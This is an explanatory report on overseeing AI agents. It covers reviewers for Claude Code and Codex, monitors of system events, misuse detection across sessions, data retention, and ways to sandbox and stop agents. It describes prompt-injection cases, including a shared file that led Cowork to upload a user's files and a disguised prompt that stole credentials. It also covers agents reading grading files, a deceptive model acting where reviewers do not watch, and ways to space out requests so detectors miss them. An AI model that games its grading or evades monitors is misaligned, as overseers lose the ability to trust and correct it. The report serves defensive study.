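A later experiment gives a better comparison between people and the automatic reviewer because both judged the same commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection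 rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a careful engineer guarding a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. Still, the gap is very large, and evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, since users were approving 97% of prompts by August. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests that people review properly when they get fewer and more meaningful decisions.

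Adding human approval to the automatic reviewer would have helped little in this study. The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans, unless the user or administrator has chosen another setting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

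### How automatic review works

In auto mode, an action goes through up to three checks before it runs.

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own rules permit. It sets aside rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that the user can inspect and undo them later.
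3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer. A fast first pass answers yes or no. If it flags the action, the reviewer looks again and reasons about it before deciding.

The slower second look reduces false alarms. The first pass alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocks only 0.4%. But the second look also raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

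Anthropic gives the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer toward approval. It leaves out tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them (prompt injection). A separate check on Anthropic's servers scans tool results for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. The drawback is that the reviewer sometimes can't determine where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up the job it is asking to cancel or guessed its name.

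The decision to skip file edits may matter more than the reviewer's accuracy. The technology outlet Machine Heart reported in *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous system-administration tasks. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the reviewer. The tasks were much harder to judge than ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. In many projects, editing a settings file can have the same effect as running a command, and deployers of such projects shouldn't rely on the reviewer to catch risky edits.

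OpenAI put its reviewer in a similar place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second Codex agent that decides whether the main agent may do something outside its sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and received no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, which fits OpenAI's general estimate of roughly 200 times fewer stops.

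The Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%. The reviewers also receive different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the Codex reviewer gets relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where a detail came from, but malicious text in a tool result can also reach it.

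Both companies limit how long an agent can keep trying after a refusal. Codex ends the current turn after three rejections in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI says that if the Codex reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run. If the action ran anyway, an attacker would have a reason to make the reviewer fail.

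Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the July 2026 versions of both products. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. Most of this gap probably came from the models rather than the reviewers. With no reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude on average and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's reviewer therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had updated the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

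As Trębacz and colleagues point out, neither reviewer is a defence against a model that is deliberately hiding its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor. The researchers recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well, which involves the company that runs the model.

### Two cases from Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its original desktop version ran in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system, and could use only the folders the user had shared with it. A proxy let traffic out only to approved domains, which had to include Anthropic's because Cowork can't work without calling the model.

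An outside researcher showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a shared file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to Anthropic's approved address. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything a program can do there.

Anthropic's servers couldn't solve this on their own, because nothing in the upload showed that it came from Cowork rather than another customer's program. Anthropic therefore put a new proxy inside the VM, where it could match traffic to its session. The proxy lets a request through to Anthropic only if it carries the key issued to that VM, so a request with someone else's key fails.

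Code that took full control of the VM could presumably tamper with a proxy inside it. A proxy outside the VM is harder to tamper with but may have less information about where a request came from. In Cowork's newer cloud version, all traffic leaving the sandbox passes through an outside proxy that the sandbox can't change, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*.

The VM also hid the agent from the customer's security team. Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches programs, files and connections on their computers for signs of an attack. This software can detect the VM as a single program but can't inspect what's inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

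Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop out of the VM and left only code execution inside. EDR software can therefore presumably observe the loop's own file reads and web requests on the user's computer, but still not the commands Claude runs. EDR software can also guard the VM's files from outside. Elastic's *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* describes a rule that alerts if someone changes the VM's boot files. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, where the customer's EDR software can't observe any of it.

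Microsoft has instead extended its endpoint security software to cover agents that run directly on employees' computers. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) describes a preview of Microsoft Defender that finds more than 20 kinds of local agent. In June, it could block malicious activity in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent as it happened. The customer's security team runs the software, so the monitor doesn't depend on the company that made the agent.

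### Model traffic compared with system events

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test how much it helps a monitor to see system events, such as the files a program opens and the servers it contacts. Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy, which runs an agent in an isolated VM and applies fixed rules to every system call (a program's request to the operating system). The rules cover actions such as reading private keys and contacting a server that isn't on the task's approved list.

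Bühler and colleagues gave Codex tasks with tampered instructions that told it to run a malicious script. They ran one case from each of five kinds of attack five times, along with 25 control runs without the malicious instruction. Codex carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 tampered runs. AgentSpy detected 14 of those attacks and raised no false alarms in the other runs.

All four misses involved the same backdoor, which added an attacker's address to the project's settings but did not yet send anything there. Each system call was permitted, so none matched AgentSpy's rules.

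The experiment shows that system events reveal attacks that may appear in the agent's log as a single ordinary command. It doesn't show how many of the 18 a good monitor would have caught from the log alone, because Bühler and colleagues didn't test one. A monitor in the loop that read the script before allowing it to run might have caught some, perhaps including the backdoor.

AgentSpy also revealed odd behaviour in successful runs. Bühler and colleagues inspected 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. In 16 of them, the agent had done something unrelated to the task in at least one run, such as contacting an irrelevant website. In six, all with the same model, it had read the files used to grade its work.

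System events don't show why an agent did something, so some tools match them to the agent's exchanges with the model. *AgentSight* (Zheng and Yu, 2025) does this by capturing the agent's messages to the model along with events from the kernel. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such matching fails when the effect comes much later. If an agent schedules a program to run in an hour, the operating system starts it after the agent has finished, and nothing in that event links the program to the agent. The *AgentLoupe* tool labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to the files, programs and connections that result.

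In two trials, AgentLoupe traced a delayed attack back to the exchange that caused it. Bao and colleagues argue that a conversation log alone would have missed the later program, and that a system event log alone would not have linked it to the request. They haven't measured how often their labels are wrong. They also inferred from AgentSight's design that it would fail on these attacks, without running it alongside AgentLoupe to check. Their result is a good reason to combine the two kinds of data, but it doesn't provide a detection rate.

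*APTInvestBench* (2026), a study of ordinary computer intrusions, measured how many of an attacker's actions the available records could support. Full records supported 97.3%, records from the attacked machines alone 85.3%, and network records alone 37.3%. Either kind was enough on its own for 25.3% of the actions, so 60% could be established only from the machines and 12% only from the network. The attackers weren't AI agents, so the percentages may not carry over, but the study suggests that a company that can afford only one of these monitors should put it on the machine.

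### Whether several monitors are worth the cost

The best argument for placing monitors in several positions is that each fails for different reasons. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a harmful prompt disguised as routine work. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions would have had little reason to flag them, because the instructions came from the user. Limits on network access and on which files the agent could read would still have worked.

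An extra monitor adds coverage only if it checks actions the others miss. Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 test actions, seven of which were tool calls. The loop's permission system checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. Adding a gateway gave more detail about each call but covered no additional actions. ActPlane, which works in the kernel, missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the other eight actions. A monitor in the loop and one in the kernel would together have covered 14 of the 15. The test measured only whether an action reached a monitor, not whether the monitor made the right decision.

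The kernel monitors add fairly little overhead. AgentLoupe slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from AgentSpy, though with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one.

Reviewing actions with a language model takes more computation. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested this on 149 recorded runs of office tasks. Reviewing every action caught 81.5% of the harmful runs and used about 47,800 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run. When simple rules chose which actions to review, token use fell to 14,600 per run and detection fell to 72.8%. False alarms also fell, from 11.8% of the harmless runs to 5.9%. The rules needed tuning on earlier failures, and without that tuning the selective reviewer caught only 37% of the harmful runs.

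Selective review missed harmful actions in some runs that full review caught. In two of these runs, the action was a click in a web browser. The log recorded the button's number instead of its text, so the rules couldn't identify what the agent had clicked. A deployer could fix this by improving the log, which would cost less than reviewing everything.

False alarms take up staff time. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested general-purpose detectors against attacks that change an agent's own stored files. The broad detectors caught most or all of the attacks but also flagged normal work, and one raised alerts on 26 of 28 attack-free runs. AgentSpy avoided false alarms with narrow rules and a list of approved servers for each task, but someone has to write and maintain those rules and lists.

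OpenAI reduces this work by using one monitor to interpret another's alerts. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that when the company's endpoint software flags something Codex did, an AI system looks up the user's request and the agent's recent actions in the Codex logs. It then helps the security team decide whether the event was normal, a mistake or an attack. This review happens after the event, but Anthropic argues that live checks are also needed for data theft, because the log may later show only a successful, authorised request.

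Privacy is also a reason not to install every possible monitor. AgentLoupe reads messages to the model before the computer encrypts them, so an employer using it could read everything its staff type to an agent. OpenAI advises companies to leave the text of prompts out of exported logs unless their policy explicitly permits storing it. Network monitoring isn't necessarily less intrusive. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites research that inferred the topic of 53% of an AI assistant's responses from encrypted traffic, and warns that this comes close to reading content that company monitoring should avoid. It suggests finding unapproved agents with simpler rules that don't require reading the conversation, such as an alert when a program looks up a model provider's address and then starts a command shell.

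## Keeping records to detect misuse across sessions

A monitor that checks each request separately can miss misuse spread across several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. In one conversation, someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then in another asks about remote access or security tools. Many engineers have good reasons to ask either question, but the two together may be preparation for an attack.

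To connect the conversations, a detector needs some record of the first when the second takes place. But many businesses use AI models under zero data retention (ZDR), so the provider keeps no such record. Amazon Bedrock customers, for example, get ZDR through a setting called "none", according to AWS's *Data retention*.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), automated classifiers can block single requests as they arrive. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that people can review them and the company can file the reports that US law requires.

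### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning a cyberattack. A detector looks for a kind of question that appears twice as often in attackers' sessions as in honest users'. By Bayes' rule, each session with such a question doubles the odds that the account belongs to an attacker, so after *n* of them the odds are 2ⁿ to 99,999.

| Sessions with such a question | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
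|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 50,000 | 0.002% |
| 10 | 1 to 98 | 1% |
| 17 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 20 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

A detector that forgot each session would arrive at 0.002% twenty times in a row and never raise an alarm.

The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent once we know whether the user is honest. In practice they often aren't. A professional security tester asks about break-ins every day, so the twentieth such session adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a tester whose sessions look exactly like an attacker's. There are then 100 testers for every attacker, and the probability of misuse never rises above about 1%, however many sessions the detector reads. Telling the two apart requires knowing the user's job, which the user's employer usually knows.

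The number of sessions needed to justify an alarm depends on the cost of a false alarm. Acting makes sense when the odds of misuse exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed attack. If a missed attack costs $1 million and a false alarm costs $100 of an analyst's time, four sessions are enough. If the response is to cut off a hospital's agents, and doing so wrongly also costs $1 million, the provider should wait for 17 sessions.

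The drawbacks of the four-session rule look small only if privacy is left out. At four sessions, there are about 6,250 innocent accounts for every guilty one, and an analyst who checks them all reads a lot of confidential text.

An attacker can also exploit the limits of the record. If the detector can read only the last 30 days, an attacker who waits three days between sessions never has more than about ten within that window, and the probability stays near 1%. An attacker who splits twenty sessions evenly among four accounts reaches only 0.03% on each, unless the detector can link the accounts.

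In this simple example, the detector could delete every conversation and keep only the running odds. A real detector probably needs more, because an early question may look significant only after a later one, and nobody can search deleted text for a newly discovered kind of attack. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that any system that detects behaviour over time has to store some information, and the companies disagree about how much original content they need beyond the warning signal.

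### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. It classed both as Covered Models, its term for models capable enough to need extra safeguards. Customers could keep zero data retention (ZDR) for older models, but to use the new ones they had to let their prompts and outputs be stored for 30 days, whichever company sold them access.

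Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason for retaining data. An attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Each may look like an isolated odd request, but the attack is easy to recognise from the whole series. Anthropic also says that a classifier may recognise state espionage and data extortion campaigns only across many requests.

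By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

The new rule caused particular trouble on Amazon Bedrock, which many companies had chosen because AWS ran the models and kept conversations away from the models' developers. In June, AWS's *Data retention* listed only one permitted setting for the new models, "provider_data_share". By using it, a customer instructed AWS to keep the data and share it with the model's developer. AWS warned in its launch post that the data would then leave AWS's data and security boundary.

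Customers raised several objections, which appear in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*:

- Anthropic would become another company handling the customer's data, so regulated firms would have to amend contracts and review the legal basis for each use.
- Hospitals and other US health organisations need a special agreement with any company that handles patient data on their behalf. Many had one with AWS, but it might not cover Anthropic.
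- European companies worried that US authorities could demand the stored data from Anthropic. AWS is also a US company, so this objection was mainly about adding a second one.

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features without its neutral position between customers and developers.

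Farris also criticised the launch. AWS released the sharing setting in the same minute as the models, with no warning to security teams. Administrators could block it across an organisation, but AWS put the instructions in a subsection of its documentation. AWS also logged changes to the setting under a different event source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so an alert that covered only the usual source would have missed an employee turning on data sharing.

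The models were on Bedrock for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both for all users, citing a US export-control directive. The withdrawal was unrelated to retention, and Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock.

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular, and risky for the company if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic expected to lose business over the rule, which makes it harder to dismiss the safety argument as a pretext for collecting data.

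### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Under zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

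When the automated system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to take action against the account. Its staff can't open the conversation even then. A customer that wants to appeal or explain can send OpenAI the relevant text.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, worried about misuse spread over several requests. It also wanted to detect agents that drift from their users' aims, such as one that keeps working after being told to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, and that Bloomberg named Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers.

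OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Neither the paper nor a launch notice was easy to find in early December 2026, though OpenAI may still have met its date. The August description is therefore best treated as a plan. It doesn't explain how the detector accesses encrypted text or how outsiders could check that no person reads it.

OpenAI has at least acknowledged that such systems raise hard problems. Sai Deep Tetali leads its Private Stack team, which builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that confidential computing and remote attestation, which use hardware to protect data and prove what software is running, can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

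### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's discussions with more than 100 companies, including large US banks. Most accepted the case for monitoring, but many of the regulated ones couldn't let Anthropic hold the text. Some handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and strict rules govern who may read them. The companies' own reviewers already have the necessary training and clearance.

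EFS entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on the 24th. A day later, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, described how it works:

1. The customer's prompts and outputs go into storage in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
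2. An automated detector reads the recent traffic. It looks for patterns such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or signs that someone has stolen an access key.
3. If it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or outputs.
4. The customer's security team collects the case, looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do.

Anthropic runs the detector for customers who buy from it directly or through the Claude Platform on AWS. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs it and the data stays in that company's environment. Microsoft's platform, Foundry, didn't yet support EFS in November.

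The detector has to read the text, so the customer's keys mainly protect the stored copy from everyone else. They presumably also let the customer cut off the detector's access. Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover what would then happen to the customer's access to the model.

Customers can use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, but they have to choose each protection separately. A company that chooses only its own storage may not have ruled out review by Anthropic's staff.

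Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now also has to staff the alert queue. The article notes that Anthropic hasn't explained why detection needs 30 days in particular. It also notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much recent traffic the EFS detector reads, so customers can't work out how far apart an attacker would have to space sessions to avoid detection. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

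There is some evidence that agents are being misused across sessions. Pogorelec cites Anthropic's September report on an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Such cases are a reason to keep some kind of record, but they don't show who should hold it.

While EFS was being prepared, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, and later on Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply to this traffic. But Anthropic introduced the June rule to close a gap in detection, and it has accepted that gap for these customers for several months.

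### What the cloud companies keep

AWS changed its rule when Fable 5.1 arrived around the start of September. Customers had to choose a setting called "aws_review", which keeps the text inside AWS's boundary and lets AWS staff review it. This addressed the objection to data leaving AWS, but not the objection to storing it.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* set out the rule for Fable 5 and 5.1 in November. AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, may have staff review what its classifiers flag, and doesn't share the retained data with the models' developers. Customers eligible for EFS get ZDR until 31 December 2026, when the 30-day rule starts to apply to them too. AWS described customer-held keys and storage as planned, but Pogorelec reported that EFS was already available on Bedrock. A Bedrock customer that relies on temporary ZDR should check before the end of the year whether EFS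 is available for its account.

Google's logging rules vary by model and customer contract, according to Google Cloud. For most of its own models, Google may keep prompts for up to 90 days, but only if a classifier has flagged them. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than the standard online terms, are exempt by default from the 90-day logging and from human review of the Gemini 4 Argon logs.

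The strictest rules apply to other companies' most capable models, which Google calls "Advanced AI". Google keeps a log of every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer can run automated tools on them. Google's staff may assess flagged prompts. Customers can get zero data retention (ZDR) for some models, but only if the developer approves.

These rules cover OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol as well as all versions of Claude Fable. A company that chooses OpenAI for its promise of zero data retention could therefore find that Google logs everything by default. On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS keeps OpenAI traffic only if a classifier flags it, though this rule doesn't apply to a few open-weight models.

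Google and Anthropic also give conflicting accounts of where Fable 5 data goes. Google requires customers to enable sharing of the data with Anthropic, while Anthropic states that the data stays in Google's cloud. One account may be out of date, but a customer with confidential data should get a written answer about which is correct.

On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic sets data retention by Azure subscription, the unit Microsoft uses to group a customer's services. A company with zero data retention has to create a separate subscription for Covered Models, which keeps its other Claude traffic under the old terms.

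The table compares the main schemes as the companies and Pogorelec described them between August and November 2026. In June, Fable 5 on Bedrock came under the rule in the first row.

| Scheme and status | Stores the text | Holds the keys | Runs the detector | Reads the flags | Can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule (in force) | Anthropic | Anthropic; eligible customers can add their own | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |
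| Bedrock's rule for Fable 5 and 5.1 (in force) | AWS | AWS; customer keys planned | AWS | AWS staff | AWS |
| Google's "Advanced AI" rule (in force) | Google | Google | Google and the developer | Google staff | Google |
| Private Safety Processing (in early testing in August) | Customer, or OpenAI in a planned option | Customer | OpenAI | Customer; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer and OpenAI |
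| EFS with all options on (public beta) | Customer | Customer | Anthropic, AWS or Google | Customer | Customer; the provider's role is unclear |

### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's access key, the bank's security team has good reason to act and can quickly check whether an employee made the requests. The same is true when an agent exceeds its instructions. The bank also knows which of its staff are security testers, so it can dismiss many false alarms that would puzzle an outside reviewer.

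Misuse detection that reports to the customer works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. Suppose a firm's managers use Claude to build tools for breaking into competitors' systems. The detector flags the pattern and sends a Safety Case to the firm's security team, which reports to those managers. The managers can ignore it. They also now know that their current approach gets detected, so they could space out the requests or move them to another provider. Because the evidence is in the firm's own storage, they may be able to delete it too.

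Anthropic's classifiers can still block individual requests, and Anthropic vets companies before they join. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying doesn't guarantee access. A large bank is probably much more likely to suffer from a stolen key or a dishonest employee than to run a hacking campaign, so alerting the customer may be enough for most cases at the companies Anthropic admits. But vetting does little about a company that changes its behaviour after it joins.

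Anthropic can also withdraw temporary ZDR in response to misuse, but only if it learns of the misuse. In its September announcement, Anthropic did not say whether it finds out when EFS raises a flag, or what it would do if a customer ignored a serious one.

OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each flag and can act on them. But if a firm replies that the requests came from its security testers, OpenAI can't check this against the text of the requests unless the firm provides it. OpenAI then has to take the firm's word or suspend it based on a score. At odds of 10 to 1 in favor of misuse, about one suspension in eleven would hit an innocent customer. Gogia says that the customer holds the case while the vendor holds the alert, and that the burden of investigation has moved to the customer rather than disappeared.

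A similar problem arises when an attacker uses several companies' accounts. If someone with a stolen key from each of four companies runs five sessions on each key, each company's records support a probability of misuse of only 0.03%. A detector would have to combine all four companies' records to reach 91%. Anthropic has said that EFS works across sessions and accounts, but not whether it can link accounts that belong to different customers. A provider that stores everyone's text can at least try to link them.

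Having the provider's staff review flagged text, as under the 30-day rules, protects best against dishonest customers but exposes honest customers' secrets. A provider could expose less by receiving the category and severity of every serious flag, as OpenAI plans, requiring the customer to answer within a fixed time, and asking for the text only if the answer is missing or implausible. This wouldn't catch a customer who lies convincingly, but it would stop customers from ignoring the alert.

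A company using EFS can take a similar precaution internally by sending the alerts to people who don't report to the team running the agents, and storing the conversations where that team can't delete them.

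## Confining a running agent and stopping it

An alert helps only if someone can act on it in time. Until someone acts, the damage depends on how tightly the host has confined the agent. Anthropic calls the most damage a failure could do the "blast radius" and limits it differently in each of its three main agent products.

### Three isolation designs

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, runs the code it writes in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, software that adds a layer of protection between the container's programs and the server's kernel. It has no access to the user's computer, and its files disappear after the session, so a bad command can do little damage beyond the session's files. Code that escaped the container would threaten Anthropic's own systems and other customers, and most of Anthropic's security work before launch went into preventing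 that. The container doesn't limit what the agent can do through connectors to services such as GitHub.

Claude Code has to work on the user's own files, so its sandbox uses features of the user's operating system. Inside the sandbox, commands can read files but can change them only in the project folder, and they have no network access by default. A faulty agent can therefore still wreck the project. A program on the user's machine determines whether each command runs in the sandbox. If a planted instruction or a careless approval causes that program to exempt a command, the command can damage anything the user could.

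The sandbox also can't contain code that runs before the sandbox starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, a command that an attacker put in the project's settings ran as soon as a developer started Claude Code there. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before reading those settings.

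Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that didn't depend on users approving each command, and built the desktop version around a virtual machine (VM). The user's passwords and any folders the user hasn't shared stay outside the VM. The user can share a folder as read-only, with full access, or with permission to edit but not delete. Permission to edit presumably still lets an agent overwrite a document with nonsense.

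At first, Cowork's loop ran inside the VM too, and no program outside had the authority to make exceptions. This was stricter than Claude Code's design, but if the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the VM. It considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still limits which files and servers the code can reach.

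Moving the agent's loop out of the VM changes how a user can stop the agent. Shutting down the VM now ends the commands inside it, but the loop keeps running and may still have other tools. Anthropic also moved local tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) out of the VM, because they were hard to audit there and some needed access to local databases. Administrators have to decide which of these servers to allow, since the VM no longer contains them.

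### Keeping credentials and data inside

In the February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, Claude Code followed a harmful prompt in 24 of 25 runs, which shows why these boundaries matter. One step of the prompt was to read the file holding an employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside server.

The result shows that a model can reliably carry out a theft when the request appears to come from its user. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done so too. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate for such attacks.

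Egress control, which limits the outside servers the sandbox may contact, would have blocked the upload. Claude Code's standard sandbox lets commands read files, so a deployer who relies on it depends on the network rule to protect the credentials unless they block access to them separately.

A safer approach is to keep credentials out of the sandbox entirely. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic does this in two ways:

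- For a code repository, the service uses the access key to copy the repository when it sets up the sandbox. It also configures the connection so that the agent can later upload changes without handling the key.
- For tools that use MCP, the service stores the keys in a vault. The agent sends its request to a proxy, which looks up the right key for that session and contacts the outside service itself. Neither the sandbox nor the loop receives the key.

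Anthropic could instead have left a key with few permissions in the sandbox. It chose not to rely on this because limiting a key means guessing what a model can't do with it, and models keep improving. A stolen key is also worse than a misbehaving session, since a thief might use it to start new sessions with no restrictions.

Keeping keys in a vault outside the sandbox prevents the agent from stealing them, but not from misusing the access they provide. An agent that can upload code can upload bad code without ever seeing the key, so its permissions still need to be narrow. The separation does make the agent easier to stop, because the deployer can withdraw a key from the vault without searching the sandbox for copies.

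### Six ways to stop an agent

Anthropic's usage data show that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They let it work and step in when it goes wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent if the user notices the problem and has a quick way to stop it. There are six main ways, and each leaves something running:

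- Ending the process means killing the agent loop or a command. Programs that the command started, called child processes, can keep running unless someone kills them too or shuts down the whole container or VM.
- Ending the session tells the loop to take no further steps in that run. A command that has already started may still finish.
- Refusing inference means rejecting the loop's next request to the model. The agent can't choose another action, but scripts and scheduled jobs that don't need the model continue. A loop with access to a second model provider may switch to it.
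- Revoking a credential closes one system to the agent. Its other keys still work, and so do any accounts it has created for itself.
- Cutting the network stops uploads and messages. Local commands continue, including deletions, as does anything the agent has started on an outside server.
- Suspending the account blocks every session that uses it, including harmless ones. Programs already running on the deployer's machines continue.

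None of these methods can recall an email the agent has sent or undo a payment it has made. A job the agent has scheduled also survives most of them. Someone has to find and remove a job scheduled on a laptop. A job in a temporary container disappears with the container, but the agent may have set up another with an outside service.

Killing a process may not end the agent's run. Claude Managed Agents can replace a failed container or loop and continue, so stopping the agent also requires ending the session.

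In every arrangement, whoever issued a key can revoke it, and the account's owner usually can too. The table shows who can use the other five methods.

| Method | Client-side | Provider-hosted | Self-hosted sandbox | Third-party sandbox | Fully local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | Deployer | Provider | Deployer for tools, provider for loop | Sandbox company for tools, provider for loop | Deployer |
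| End the session | Deployer | Deployer or provider | Deployer or provider | Deployer or provider | Deployer |
| Refuse inference | Model's host | Provider | Provider | Provider | Deployer |
| Cut the tools' network | Deployer | Provider | Deployer | Sandbox company | Deployer |
| Suspend the account | Model's host | Provider | Provider | Provider or sandbox company | No outside account to suspend |

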